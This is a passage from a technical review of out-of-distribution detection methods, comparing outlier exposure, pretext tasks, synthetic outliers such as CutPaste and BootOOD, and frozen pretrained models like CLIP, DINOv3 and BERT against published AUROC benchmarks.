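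The validation data could add to the effect. For both CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 images from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes to tune the methods and pick the best version of each network during training. This favours networks that detect shrunken ImageNet photographs, even though no validation class appears in the test.

Having outliers from the same source as the test images does not guarantee a near-perfect score. MixOE, which trains on blends of familiar images and outliers, used the same 597 classes but reached only 83.7% on Tiny ImageNet and 78.2% on CIFAR-10. A blended image contains traces of both sources, so training on blends may have made the network rely less on those traces.

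The separate results also weaken the case for outlier exposure over rotation prediction on CIFAR-10. *RankOOD* does not list rotation prediction in its tables, so its results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have to be estimated from its near-OOD average of 92.7%. For the other methods that changed the training without using outliers, AUROC was 1.4 to 2.8 points higher on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100. If the same is true for rotation prediction, its AUROC on CIFAR-100 was between 91% and 92%, slightly better than outlier exposure's 90.5%.

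By the same reasoning, rotation prediction would score about 71% to 75% on CIFAR-10 images with a CIFAR-100 classifier. Outlier exposure scores higher, at 76.7%, but the ordinary classifier beats both with 78.5%. If all near-OOD inputs were like CIFAR-10 images, they would have to make up more than half of all OOD inputs, rather than 37%, for outlier exposure to do better overall than rotation prediction.

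In ImageNet-200, the familiar images and training outliers both come from ImageNet-1K, so a detector can't separate them by source. The test outliers in SSB-hard also come from ImageNet, as do those in the one-class ImageNet-30 test. The method did extremely well on ImageNet-30 but gained only two points on SSB-hard, so a shared source is not enough to make outlier exposure work well.

The number of familiar classes may explain the difference. A dragonfly detector can reject most other things by learning a few features of dragonflies, but a classifier with 200 varied classes has to reject unknown objects that share features with many of its classes. It has also already learned from its class labels much of what it could learn from the outliers, so there is less room to improve on the ordinary classifier.

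### Later comparisons

Wang and colleagues tested outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 in two ways. One test used outliers from other datasets, and the other split related classes into familiar and unknown ones. Outlier exposure was close to perfect on many of the outliers from other datasets. It often helped with unknown classes too, but not as much. This fits the *OpenOOD v1.5* results, where a change of dataset made outliers easier to detect.

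One of the datasets that Wang and colleagues used, a resized version of LSUN, is also easier than it should be. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because its images have visible processing artefacts.

*RankOOD* compares its method with more than 30 others, but it takes the outlier exposure figures from *OpenOOD v1.5*, so its agreement with the earlier results does not independently confirm them. It also calls one of its three familiar datasets Tiny ImageNet, although the figures and test sets are those of ImageNet-200.

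The method trains the network to rank the classes in a fixed order for each familiar class. For an airplane, for example, the network should always rank the other nine CIFAR-10 classes the same way. An unfamiliar image is less likely to produce that order. The table compares the method's average AUROC over the three familiar datasets with averages calculated from the *OpenOOD v1.5* results.

| Method | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
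|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, MSP | 83.9% | 86.2% |
| Rotation prediction | 83.6% | 92.5% |
| Outlier exposure | 89.3% | 88.8% |
| *RankOOD*'s method | 85.4% | 89.7% |

The best far-OOD average in *RankOOD*'s tables is 91.2%, so rotation prediction would have ranked first if the tables had included it. The paper's method beats rotation prediction on near-OOD images, and on ImageNet-200 it slightly beats outlier exposure (85.3% to 84.8%) without using outliers. The near-OOD average for outlier exposure includes its near-perfect scores on Tiny ImageNet. *RankOOD* warns that outlier exposure is biased towards the outliers it saw in training.

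### How to make a comparison fair

A fair comparison uses the same network, the same random image alterations and a similar amount of tuning for both signals. The 2019 comparison on ImageNet-30 tested five versions of the pretext detector but only one version of outlier exposure. Picking the best of several versions on the test data inflates its score, even when all of them are equally good. If the scores of five equally good detectors have random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the highest-scoring detector will on average appear 1.2 points better than it is.

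Researchers should choose the transformations and the training outliers with validation data that shares neither classes nor sources with the test outliers. They should also use a strong version of each method. The reruns show how much a weak baseline can distort a comparison, and CSI's low accuracy on CIFAR-100 suggests the same problem. Reporting classification accuracy alongside AUROC reveals such failures.

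The training outliers must not include any test classes. A tool such as WordNet makes checking for overlap more thorough, because it finds related class names as well as exact matches.

A researcher can measure the effect of the image source by testing on three groups of outliers, all from unseen classes. One group comes from the same source as the familiar images, one from the same source as the training outliers, and one from elsewhere. If outlier exposure beats the pretext task only on the second group, the network has probably learned to recognise the source of the training outliers.

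Another test uses photographs of familiar classes from the same source as the outliers. CIFAR-100 includes bottles, so a researcher could shrink ImageNet photographs of bottles and run a CIFAR-100 detector on them. These photographs count as familiar under the usual rule for classifiers. If the detector flags nearly all of them, its high score on Tiny ImageNet is weak evidence that it can recognise unknown objects.

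A comparison also needs several training runs, especially when the differences are small. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, *RankOOD* lists an AUROC of 80.7% for outlier exposure on handwritten digits, with a standard deviation of 5.8 points over three runs. The ordinary classifier has 76.1%, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. The difference is 4.6 points, and its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{5.8^2}{3}+\frac{1.9^2}{3}} \approx 3.5$$

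A difference of 1.3 standard errors could easily be due to chance. If the standard deviations stayed the same, this difference would reach two standard errors with about seven runs of each method.

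## Using both signals in one detector

A detector can train on outliers and a pretext task together. In their 2019 paper on self-supervision, Hendrycks and colleagues added outlier exposure to their one-class detector that predicts rotations and shifts. Other methods combine the two ideas by making outliers from the familiar data.

### Predicting transformations only on familiar images

The network learns to predict the rotation and both shifts on familiar images, as it does when trained without outliers. On outliers, it learns to give every possible answer equal probability in each of these three outputs.

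The familiarity score adds up the probabilities of the true answers over all 36 versions of an image. A familiar image scores 36 × 3 = 108 if the network assigns probability 1 to every true answer. An outlier scores 36 × (1/4 + 1/3 + 1/3) = 33 if the network's outputs are even. Training on the pretext task alone does not push outliers down to 33.

During training, the program rotates and shifts the outliers as well as the familiar images. Otherwise, the network could recognise many familiar images by the traces left by shifting, which no outlier would have. It would also not be trained on rotated outliers, although the program rotates every new image at test time.

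The best possible output can be derived as before. For rotation alone, with weight λ on the outlier loss, it is

$$q^*(r\,|\,R_r(x)) = \frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda\,\bar p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\sum_s p_{\text{in}}(R_s(x))+4\lambda\,\bar p_{\text{out}}(x)}$$

where p̄_out(x) is the density of the outliers, averaged over the four rotations of x. Where there are only outliers, the output is 1/4. Without outlier exposure, the loss did not constrain the output there, so this is what the outliers add.

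The formula also gives an output of 1/4 for familiar objects if they point in all four directions equally often, whatever the outliers are. Training on outliers therefore can't fix a pretext task that doesn't suit the familiar data. A binary classifier trained on the same outliers doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't predict rotations.

### What the pretext task adds

On one-class CIFAR-10, outlier exposure alone can match the combined detector. When Ruff and colleagues reran outlier exposure with the same outlier collection, a plain binary classifier reached an average AUROC of 96.1%, compared with 95.6% for the combined detector. The two signals had seemed complementary because earlier results were only 87.3% for outlier exposure alone and 90.1% for the pretext task alone.

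| Familiar class | Both signals, 2019 | Plain classifier, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 90.4% | 96.4% |
| Car | 99.3% | 98.8% |
| Bird | 93.7% | 93.0% |
| Cat | 88.1% | 90.0% |
| Deer | 97.4% | 97.1% |
| Dog | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Frog | 97.1% | 98.0% |
| Horse | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| Ship | 98.7% | 98.1% |
| Truck | 98.5% | 97.7% |

The combined detector did better on seven of the ten classes, but by 1.2 points at most. It lost six points on airplanes, which fits the formula because airplanes vary in orientation. Without airplanes, the averages are practically equal, at 96.2% and 96.1%.

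This comparison can't show whether the pretext task still adds anything, because the two detectors used different networks and different random image alterations. Any benefit for upright objects is small and requires 36 passes through the network per image instead of one. The pretext task might help more when the training outliers match the familiar data less well than they did here, but Hendrycks and colleagues did not test this. They also reported no combined result for ImageNet-30, and for classifiers trained with labels they only suggested that combining the signals could help.

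Adding outliers to a pretext method can also make detection worse, as Tack and colleagues found with CSI, their contrastive method. They explain that the contrastive loss also pushes the outliers apart, an extra task that does not help detection. A loss that only separates outliers from familiar images might avoid this. Liznerski and colleagues mention a version of CSI with outliers as a possible improvement but leave it to future work.

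### Reject classes with automatic labels

In *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) train a labelled classifier with several reject classes. Training works as follows:

1. The network learns the familiar classes from labelled images, for 100 epochs on the CIFAR datasets.
2. Training continues for another 100 epochs on batches that contain five times as many unlabelled outliers as labelled familiar images. The network now also uses its extra outputs for reject classes, five for CIFAR-10 and ten for CIFAR-100.
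3. If the network's highest output for an outlier is a reject class, that class becomes the outlier's label. Otherwise, the program picks a reject class at random.
4. The network trains on the classification loss for the familiar images plus five times the classification loss for the outliers.

The OOD score is the sum of the reject probabilities. Suppose the animal classifier has two reject classes, A and B, and gives a car probabilities of 0.4 for horse, 0.1 for dog, 0.1 for cat, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The score is 0.4. Horse has the highest probability, so the program labels the car with a reject class chosen at random. If it chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.30. If B later has the highest probability, at 0.4, the car keeps that label and the loss falls to 0.92. The score rises to 0.4 plus A's remaining probability.

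The method is a form of outlier exposure, because it requires images known to be outliers and the network solves no pretext task on the familiar data. It is self-supervised only in that the outliers' labels come from the network's own predictions.

The table compares it with ordinary outlier exposure. "Other datasets" is the average over house numbers, textures and two sets of scenes, and false alarms are OOD-based FPR95 values.

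| Familiar data | Test outliers | AUROC, outlier exposure | AUROC, several reject classes | False alarms, outlier exposure | False alarms, several reject classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Other datasets | 96.7% | 98.7% | 14.4% | 5.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 92.9% | 93.8% | 26.6% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Other datasets | 82.3% | 90.9% | 57.5% | 34.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 77.5% | 77.7% | 60.0% | 57.8% |

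The gains are large on other datasets but almost disappear when the outliers come from the other CIFAR dataset. Longer training may also explain some of the gains. This method used about 30% of 80 Million Tiny Images over its 100 epochs, whereas the short fine-tuning of 2018 often used about 1%.

It is also unclear how much the extra reject classes matter. On CIFAR-10, Mohseni and colleagues tried 14 settings between 1 and 50 reject classes, and the standard deviation in AUROC was only 0.31 points, so a single class must have worked nearly as well as several. On CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 5.4 points, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that the number of classes has only a mild effect. They chose that number by detection performance, and anyone doing the same would need validation outliers.

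The choice of outliers mattered more on CIFAR-10 than on CIFAR-100. Replacing Tiny Images with a shrunken ImageNet-22K reduced average AUROC from 97.4% to 90.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 88.2% to 85.0% on CIFAR-100. Blending the ImageNet outliers with familiar images recovered about one point on each. Jiang and colleagues had found the opposite ranking of the two collections on CIFAR-100, but they used a small subset of the web photographs and different test sets, so neither collection is better in general.

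The detector also lowers the classifier's error rate on the images it accepts, because it rejects some ambiguous familiar ones. At the threshold that catches 95% of outliers, the error rate on CIFAR-100 fell by an average of 11.8 points, from 23.7%, but the detector flagged about 40% of the familiar images.

In the one-class setting, the method reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10, far below the 95.6% that the 2019 combination reached with the same outlier collection. One likely reason is that the network learns very little in the first stage when there is only one class to predict.

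### CutPaste: outliers cut from familiar images

A program can also make outliers by altering familiar images. The network learns to treat the altered images as unfamiliar, as in outlier exposure, but like a pretext task, this method needs no second dataset. CSI uses rotated copies as the outliers. In *CutPaste*, Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021) use altered images to train a detector for manufacturing defects, for which random photographs are poor outliers.

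The program cuts a small rectangle out of a familiar image, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it somewhere else in the same image. A network then learns to tell altered images from intact ones. If g(x) is the probability it gives to "altered" and CP(x) is the altered copy, the loss is

$$-\log\big(1-g(x)\big)-\log g\big(\text{CP}(x)\big)$$

This is the loss of a binary classifier trained with outlier exposure, with altered copies as the outliers. Li and colleagues also make this connection.

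At test time, however, they don't use the classifier's output. They fit a Gaussian distribution to the network's features on intact training images and use the distance from it as the OOD score:

$$\tfrac12\,(f(x)-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f(x)-\mu)$$

Here f(x) is the feature vector, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the feature vectors of intact images. A difference of 2 from the mean adds 0.5 to the score in a direction where intact images have a variance of 4, but adds 8 where their variance is 0.25. A crack that doesn't look like a pasted patch can therefore still score high if its features are unusual in some other way.

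On MVTec-AD, the content of the patch made a large difference:

| Patch in the altered images | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Grey rectangle | 71.3% |
| Rectangle in the image's average colour | 73.9% |
| Rectangle in a random colour | 76.1% |
| Patch with altered colours ("confetti noise") | 77.8% |
| Patch from elsewhere in the image | 90.9% |

A network can easily recognise a grey rectangle without learning what an intact object looks like. A piece of the same object has the right colours and texture, so the network has to detect that it is in the wrong place or interrupts a pattern.

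Long, thin patches, which look more like scratches, raised AUROC to 93.5%. Training the network to treat intact images, ordinary patches and thin patches as three classes raised AUROC to 95.2%. With random photographs, Liznerski and colleagues had reached about 70% at best, though they used different networks and scores.

On cables, the best version overall scored 80.6%, below both ordinary patches alone (87.1%) and rotation prediction (85.3%). On screws, it scored 86.3%, while rotation prediction scored 35.8%, which is worse than guessing. The screws in these photographs lie at different angles, so their rotation is hard to predict.

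CutPaste seems to work without closely imitating real defects. In a two-dimensional plot of the network's features, pasted patches and real defects hardly overlapped, but both were separate from intact images. Li and colleagues also tested CutPaste on digits, squares, ellipses and hearts placed on intact images, where it averaged 98.3%, compared with 81.5% for training with grey rectangles. This test is less demanding than it seems, because these anomalies are also pasted patches.

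### BootOOD: outliers made from features

*BootOOD*, by Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), applies the idea to classifiers trained on labelled data and to near-OOD inputs. It makes outliers by mixing feature vectors instead of altering images.

BootOOD relies on neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in a classifier's training. The feature vectors of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the class averages lie at about the same distance m from the overall centre, with equal angles between them. To let this pattern develop, BootOOD begins with ordinary training, for about 70 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 100 on ImageNet-200.

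It then takes two familiar images from different classes and mixes their feature vectors with weights w and 1 − w. For two class averages, measured from the centre, the squared length of the mixture is

$$m^2\big[1-2w(1-w)(1-\cos\theta)\big],\qquad \cos\theta=-\frac{1}{C-1}$$

where C is the number of classes. With ten classes and equal weights, the mixture is 0.67 times as long as a class average. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.89 times as long. Mixtures are therefore always closer to the centre than the classes themselves.

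The training loss reinforces this difference. The program assigns each mixture one of several target distances, all shorter than the typical distance of familiar features, and the loss penalises the squared error. An extra output layer learns to predict which target each mixture received. Another penalty keeps mixtures from pointing in the direction of any familiar class. Only familiar images enter the classification loss, and the extra layer is dropped after training, so the detector needs just one pass per image.

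The published algorithm rescales every mixture to length 1 before applying the distance loss. This is puzzling because it removes the difference in length that the derivation relies on. Anyone reimplementing the method should check this step against working code.

The table shows BootOOD's AUROC beside results from *OpenOOD v1.5*, whose test protocol it follows.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | Ordinary classifier, MSP | Rotation prediction | BootOOD | Outlier exposure |
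|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near-OOD | 88.0% | 92.7% | 92.4% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far-OOD | 90.7% | 96.6% | 96.3% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near-OOD | 80.3% | 76.4% | 83.1% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | Near-OOD | 83.3% | 81.6% | 84.2% | 84.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | Far-OOD | 90.1% | 92.6% | 89.3% | 89.0% |

Unlike rotation prediction, BootOOD improves near-OOD detection on all three datasets, and it keeps or improves classification accuracy except for a negligible loss on CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure, which uses real outliers, still has a higher near-OOD average on each dataset. But when CIFAR-100 is the training dataset, outlier exposure scores only 76.7% on CIFAR-10 images. BootOOD probably does better on those images, because if it also scored 76.7%, it would need 89.5% on Tiny ImageNet to reach its own near-OOD average, over seven points more than the ordinary classifier scores.

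Wang and colleagues write that BootOOD beats every method trained without outliers on CIFAR-10, but they list rotation prediction with an AUROC of 86.6% on near-OOD images and a classification accuracy of only 80.2%. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports 92.7% and 95.4% for rotation prediction, which would make it about equal to BootOOD. Wang and colleagues also write that BootOOD beats the methods trained with outliers on CIFAR-100, but the 88.3% in the table contradicts this.

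The choice of score is another problem. BootOOD trains the network to give outliers shorter feature vectors, but length is a good score only on CIFAR-10:

| Score after BootOOD training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature length | 92.4% | 43.1% | 74.8% |
| Entropy of the class probabilities | 88.3% | 83.1% | 83.0% |
| MSP | 89.2% | 82.3% | 84.2% |

The main results use the best score for each dataset. Wang and colleagues say they chose it using only familiar validation data, but such data can't be used to measure how well a score separates familiar images from outliers. When MSP is used for every dataset, the near-OOD gains over the ordinary classifier are only about one to two points.

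### The differences the designer chose

Outliers made from familiar data come from the same camera or dataset as that data, so the network can't learn to tell them apart by their source, as it can with collected outliers. But they share the main weakness of pretext tasks, because the network trains only on the kinds of difference that the designer thought to make, while a large collection of photographs contains many that nobody planned.

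Li and colleagues' results on two kinds of task illustrate this limit:

| Training task | AUROC, manufacturing defects | AUROC, unknown classes (one-class CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation prediction | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| Grey rectangles | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| CutPaste | 90.9% | 69.4% |

CutPaste trains the network to detect interruptions in an object's surface, so it can miss an intact truck even when every in-distribution image shows a car. Rotation prediction has the opposite weakness and can miss a surface defect on a car.

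The same applies to features. Wang and colleagues tried both mixing feature vectors and shuffling their entries, and shuffling helped more with far-OOD inputs than with near-OOD ones. Mixing is also limited because it can only recombine features that the network already computes. If the network computes no features that distinguish a car from a horse, the car's features will lie among those of the horses rather than between two classes, where BootOOD makes its outliers.

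Training on several kinds of synthetic outlier can widen the range of outliers a detector catches, but it doesn't help on every task. CutPaste got its best average on MVTec-AD by training with both patch shapes, yet this beat both single shapes in only four of the 15 categories. A builder can hold out one kind of outlier for testing to see how well the training generalizes. The held-out kind should differ in more than shape or colour. For a detector trained on pasted patches, for example, a bent or blurred part would be a harder test than another pasted shape.

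## Whether large pretrained models make either signal unnecessary

Both signals are meant to give a network features that ordinary training may not provide. A large pretrained model has learned from millions or billions of other images, so it probably already has many of these features. A builder can then keep its weights frozen and detect OOD inputs without collecting outliers or designing a pretext task.

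Pretraining has, in a sense, already used both signals. Developers often pretrain with a self-supervised task, and the pretraining data contains many examples that would be outliers for a particular detector. Someone building a detector still needs to know whether adding either signal again, for the task at hand, improves detection.

### Detecting outliers with a frozen model

One way to use a frozen model is to measure distances between feature vectors. The builder runs the familiar images through the network once and stores their feature vectors. A new image gets a high OOD score if its vector lies far from the stored ones. The distance can be to the nearest stored vectors or, as in CutPaste, to a Gaussian distribution fitted to all of them.

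CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, offers another way because it handles both images and text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images with their captions. Its contrastive loss works like CSI's, except that it pairs each image with its caption instead of another view of the image. After training, an image of a horse has a feature vector close to that of the text "a photo of a horse".

Liznerski and colleagues turned CLIP into a one-class detector by comparing each image with two texts, "a photo of a [class]" and "a photo of something". The OOD score is the softmax probability of the second text:

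$$s(x)=\frac{e^{100\,\text{sim}(x,\,\text{something})}}{e^{100\,\text{sim}(x,\,\text{class})}+e^{100\,\text{sim}(x,\,\text{something})}}$$

Suppose an image of a horse has a similarity of 0.26 to "a photo of a horse" and 0.22 to "a photo of something". Multiplying the difference of 0.04 by 100 gives 4, and the score is 0.02. If an image of a car has similarities of 0.19 and 0.22 to the same two prompts, its score is 0.95.

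This detector needs no images of the familiar class, but it does need the name of the class, which CSI and the rotation predictors don't use. It is therefore a poor fit for a class with no common name, such as one particular machine part.

### CLIP with and without outliers

In 2022, Liznerski and colleagues tested CLIP alone, then fine-tuned it to give familiar images low scores and training outliers high ones. The fine-tuning is ordinary outlier exposure with a binary classifier, starting from CLIP's weights. The table gives average one-class AUROC.

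| Familiar data | Training outliers | CLIP alone | CLIP fine-tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small web photographs | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet-30 | Photographs from ImageNet-22K | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| Bird species | Photographs from ImageNet-22K | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| Textures | Photographs from ImageNet-22K | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Greyscale photographs | 89.0% | 94.7% |
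| MNIST, handwritten digits | Other handwritten characters | 59.0% | 96.0% |

On photographs of objects, CLIP alone beat classifiers trained from scratch with outliers, which had reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.7% on ImageNet-30. Adding outliers to CLIP could improve results only slightly on ImageNet-30, but on CIFAR-10 it still cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.5% to 0.4%.

Fine-tuning helped most on images unlike ordinary photographs. On digits, CLIP alone was barely better than guessing, perhaps partly because of the prompt, since few people would caption a scanned digit as a photo. Fine-tuning raised AUROC on digits by 37 points, but it stayed below the 98.4% of a plain classifier trained from scratch with the same kind of outliers and the 97.6% of Deep SVDD, which uses no outliers.

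Liznerski and colleagues write that, except on MNIST, CLIP alone outperforms all earlier methods trained from scratch. However, Golan and El-Yaniv's pretext task, which uses image transformations, had reached 93.5% on Fashion-MNIST, more than four points above CLIP alone, so pretext tasks were still competitive on small greyscale images.

The gains in the table don't come from the outliers alone, because fine-tuning also trained CLIP on the familiar images for the first time. PANDA, which adapts a network pretrained on ImageNet to the familiar class, allows a fairer comparison. Its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 96.2% without outliers and 98.9% with them. Both versions trained on the familiar images, so the outliers provided useful information that pretraining had not.

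### Larger models and near-OOD images

By 2026, frozen models were good enough to compete on near-OOD images too. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested 59 combinations of model and task. Most of the vision models belong to Meta's DINO family, which is trained on images without labels. The detectors used only unlabelled familiar data.

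The simpler of their two detectors fits a single Gaussian to all the familiar feature vectors. The table shows its AUROC with three sizes of DINOv3, beside the outlier exposure results from *OpenOOD v1.5*.

| Familiar data | Test outliers | DINOv3 small | DINOv3 base | DINOv3 large | Outlier exposure, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.4% | 92.3% | 97.0% | 90.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 99.7% | 99.0% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
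| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 71.4% | 79.5% | 86.5% | 82.3% |
| ImageNet-200 | NINCO | 70.0% | 80.0% | 90.8% | 87.4% |

The large model beats outlier exposure on all three near-OOD sets without using class labels or outliers. On ImageNet-200 it averages 88.7%, compared with 84.8% for outlier exposure and 81.6% for rotation prediction. But the small model averages 70.7%, below the 83.3% of an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier with MSP. Pretraining alone is therefore not enough, and someone who can only run a small model may do better with a classifier trained on the task.

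The networks differ in architecture, size and training data, so this is not a controlled comparison. It shows what a builder can get from each option, but not what outliers would add to DINOv3, because Barkley and colleagues did not fine-tune it with outliers.

The most striking result is with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the outliers. Outlier exposure had scored 76.7% on this pair, slightly worse than the ordinary classifier, but the second detector reached 94.3% with the large DINOv3. Both datasets come from the same collection of web photographs, so differences in source can't explain this result.

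That second detector, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model on the stored feature vectors. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and in doing so it learns the direction in which the density of the data rises fastest. ReSCOPED divides the squared length of this slope by the curvature of the log-density:

$$T(z)=\frac{\|\nabla\log p(z)\|^2}{-\text{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\log p(z)\big)}$$

For a standard Gaussian with 100 dimensions, the ratio is the vector's squared length divided by 100. Typical vectors have a squared length near 100 and so a ratio near 1, while a vector with a squared length of 200 has a ratio of 2. A vector at the centre has a ratio of 0. The density is highest there, but almost no real samples lie so close to the centre. ReSCOPED flags ratios that are unusually high or low for familiar data, which avoids the problem of density models that assign outliers a higher likelihood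 than familiar images.

The added complexity mattered less with larger models. On ImageNet-200, the average gap between the two detectors shrank from 9.3 points with the small DINOv3 to 0.5 with the large one. This fits the evidence from the earlier oracle experiment that the features limit detection more than the score does. Barkley and colleagues caution that they tested only two kinds of detector and that harder shifts could give different results.

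### Better training on the same data

DINOv3 combines self-supervised training with an enormous dataset, so we can't tell from its results which of the two helps. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) kept the data and architecture fixed in *One Model, Many Behaviors*. They collected 56 ResNet-50 classifiers, all trained on ImageNet-1K but in different ways, and tested each with 21 detectors that leave the trained network unchanged.

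Several of these classifiers learned their features through contrastive or related self-supervised training, and supervised training then added the class output. Their average AUROCs range from just under 80% to the high 80s, no better than those of most classifiers trained with labels and ordinary image alterations. Self-supervised training on the familiar data therefore doesn't guarantee better detection. However, none of these networks was trained specifically for detection, and CSI's gains came partly from treating rotated copies as negatives.

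The study also tested the common belief that a more accurate classifier is a better detector. Detection improved with accuracy up to the original ResNet-50's 76.2%, then declined slightly. The rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.38 below that level and −0.08 above it. Most of the less accurate models had been trained on images altered to fool them, so this training may partly explain the initial improvement.

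Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training recipes that blend images or paste parts of one into another. These recipes raise accuracy but narrow the range of the highest logits, so the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more. Detectors that rely on logits decline most, while those that use feature distances or statistics are more stable.

The right detector therefore depends on the training. Differences between kinds of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and the pairing of model and detector explained another 21%, far more than either the model or the detector did by itself. MSP separated correctly classified in-distribution images from outliers with an AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ones with only 67.7%. Distance to the nearest training features depended less on whether the classifier was right, with AUROCs of 89.1% and 84.0%.

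The study covers only one architecture, apart from a preliminary check with vision transformers that gave similar results, and it does not include outlier exposure. Still, the most accurate classifier available for download may not be the best at detection.

### Negative labels

CLIP also lets users describe outliers in words. MCM, the simplest detector for many classes, compares an image with the names of the familiar classes and scores it by the closest match. It has the same weakness as a softmax classifier, because it has to match every image to one of those names, even an image of a car when cars are not a familiar class.

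Negative labels are words for things outside the familiar classes. NegLabel, the method that introduced them to this task, takes words from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the class names. It scores an image's familiarity as the share of the softmax that goes to the class names. Suppose the familiar classes are horse, dog and cat, and an image of a car has similarities of 0.20, 0.19 and 0.18 to their names. If the negative labels include "bus", with a similarity of 0.25 to the image, and "bridge", with 0.20, the three class names together get 1% of the softmax.

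This is close to outlier exposure, but with words in place of photographs. The words are used only to compute the score at test time, so a developer can replace the list of words in minutes without retraining the network.

The words, like training outliers, can also be badly chosen. If "pony" is on the list, a photograph of a horse may match "pony" and "horse" equally well, and its familiarity score falls to about 50%. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models*, argue that NegLabel's filter can't rule out such mistakes, because similarity between CLIP's text features is only a rough guide to meaning.

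Their method treats the word list as a mixture, much as WOODS and Medix treat unlabelled images. A share τ of the words relates to the familiar classes and the rest does not. The method doesn't try to find the related words. It estimates how much they contribute to the score and subtracts that amount:

$$\frac{\frac{1-\tau}{m}\sum_{k}e^{h_k}}{\frac{1-\tau}{m}\sum_{k}e^{h_k}+\text{mean}_{\text{words}}(e^{h})-\tau\,\text{mean}_{\text{related}}(e^{h})}$$

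Here h is the similarity times 100, the sum covers the class names, and m is the number of words. Slightly altered copies of the class names' feature vectors stand in for the related words. (The paper multiplies similarities by 0.01, which would make all words count almost equally. It presumably means dividing by 0.01.)

Suppose "horse" is the only familiar class, the word list is "pony" and "bus", and τ is 0.5. An image of a horse has a similarity of 0.27 to both "horse" and "pony" and 0.17 to "bus". Its familiarity score is 50% without the correction. The correction cancels the contribution of "pony" and raises the score above 99%. An image of a car, with a similarity of 0.20 to both "horse" and "pony" and 0.25 to "bus", scores below 1% either way.

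Peng and colleagues used 12,000 words, with ImageNet-1K as the familiar data. The test outliers were images of plants and animals, two sets of scenes, and textures. MCM, which uses no negative labels, had an average AUROC of 90.8% and an ID-based FPR95 of 43.9%. The table shows how the results with negative labels depend on the source of the words.

| Word source | NegLabel: AUROC | FPR95 | With correction: AUROC | FPR95 |
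|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | 94.2% | 25.4% | 94.5% | 22.4% |
| Sample from a part-of-speech list | 92.8% | 30.6% | 93.8% | 26.9% |
| Common English words | 89.3% | 48.1% | 90.3% | 42.8% |

The source of the words matters more than the correction. With common English words, NegLabel did worse than MCM, which uses no negative labels. Most of the added errors were on plants and animals, where NegLabel's FPR95 rose from 1.9% with WordNet to 65.4%, because WordNet names many species that a list of everyday words leaves out. On scenes, the common words did about as well as WordNet. The builder therefore still has to choose outliers well, although words are much easier to collect and check than photographs.

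Further training added little in these tests. LAPT, which starts from negative labels and then tunes the text prompts, had an AUROC of 94.7% and an FPR95 of 23.4%, about the same as the corrected method achieved without any training.

All four test sets differ clearly from most ImageNet classes, so these results are weak evidence about performance on near-OOD inputs. NegLabel may do especially poorly on those inputs. If horses are in-distribution and mules are not, "mule" is the most useful negative label, but a filter that keeps the words least similar to "horse" will probably remove it.

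Large pretrained models are not suitable for every score. In the same paper, a Mahalanobis detector, which measures distance in the same way as Barkley and colleagues' simpler one, averaged only 61.5% on CLIP's features.

### Both signals on language models

Text offers a more direct test, because Barkley and colleagues list results for one language model, BERT, with each signal and with both. Google pretrained BERT to fill in missing words. The pretext version continues this task on the familiar text, while the outlier version learns to tell familiar text from an auxiliary dataset. Xu and colleagues produced these results in 2021, and Barkley and colleagues' 2026 paper lists them alongside results for frozen versions of Qwen3, a newer family of language models from Alibaba.

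CLINC150 contains requests to a virtual assistant, and its outliers are requests the assistant can't handle. SST contains film reviews, and its outliers are text from other collections. The table gives AUROC for detectors based on Mahalanobis distance.

| Model | Features | CLINC150 | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 12 layers | 76.7% | 93.3% |
| BERT with pretext task | 12 layers | 77.8% | 93.6% |
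| BERT with outliers | 12 layers | 81.2% | 97.0% |
| BERT with both | 12 layers | 82.1% | 98.1% |
| BERT, frozen | Average over words | 79.1% | 96.5% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion parameters, frozen | Average over words | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters, frozen | Average over words | 90.3% | 95.1% |

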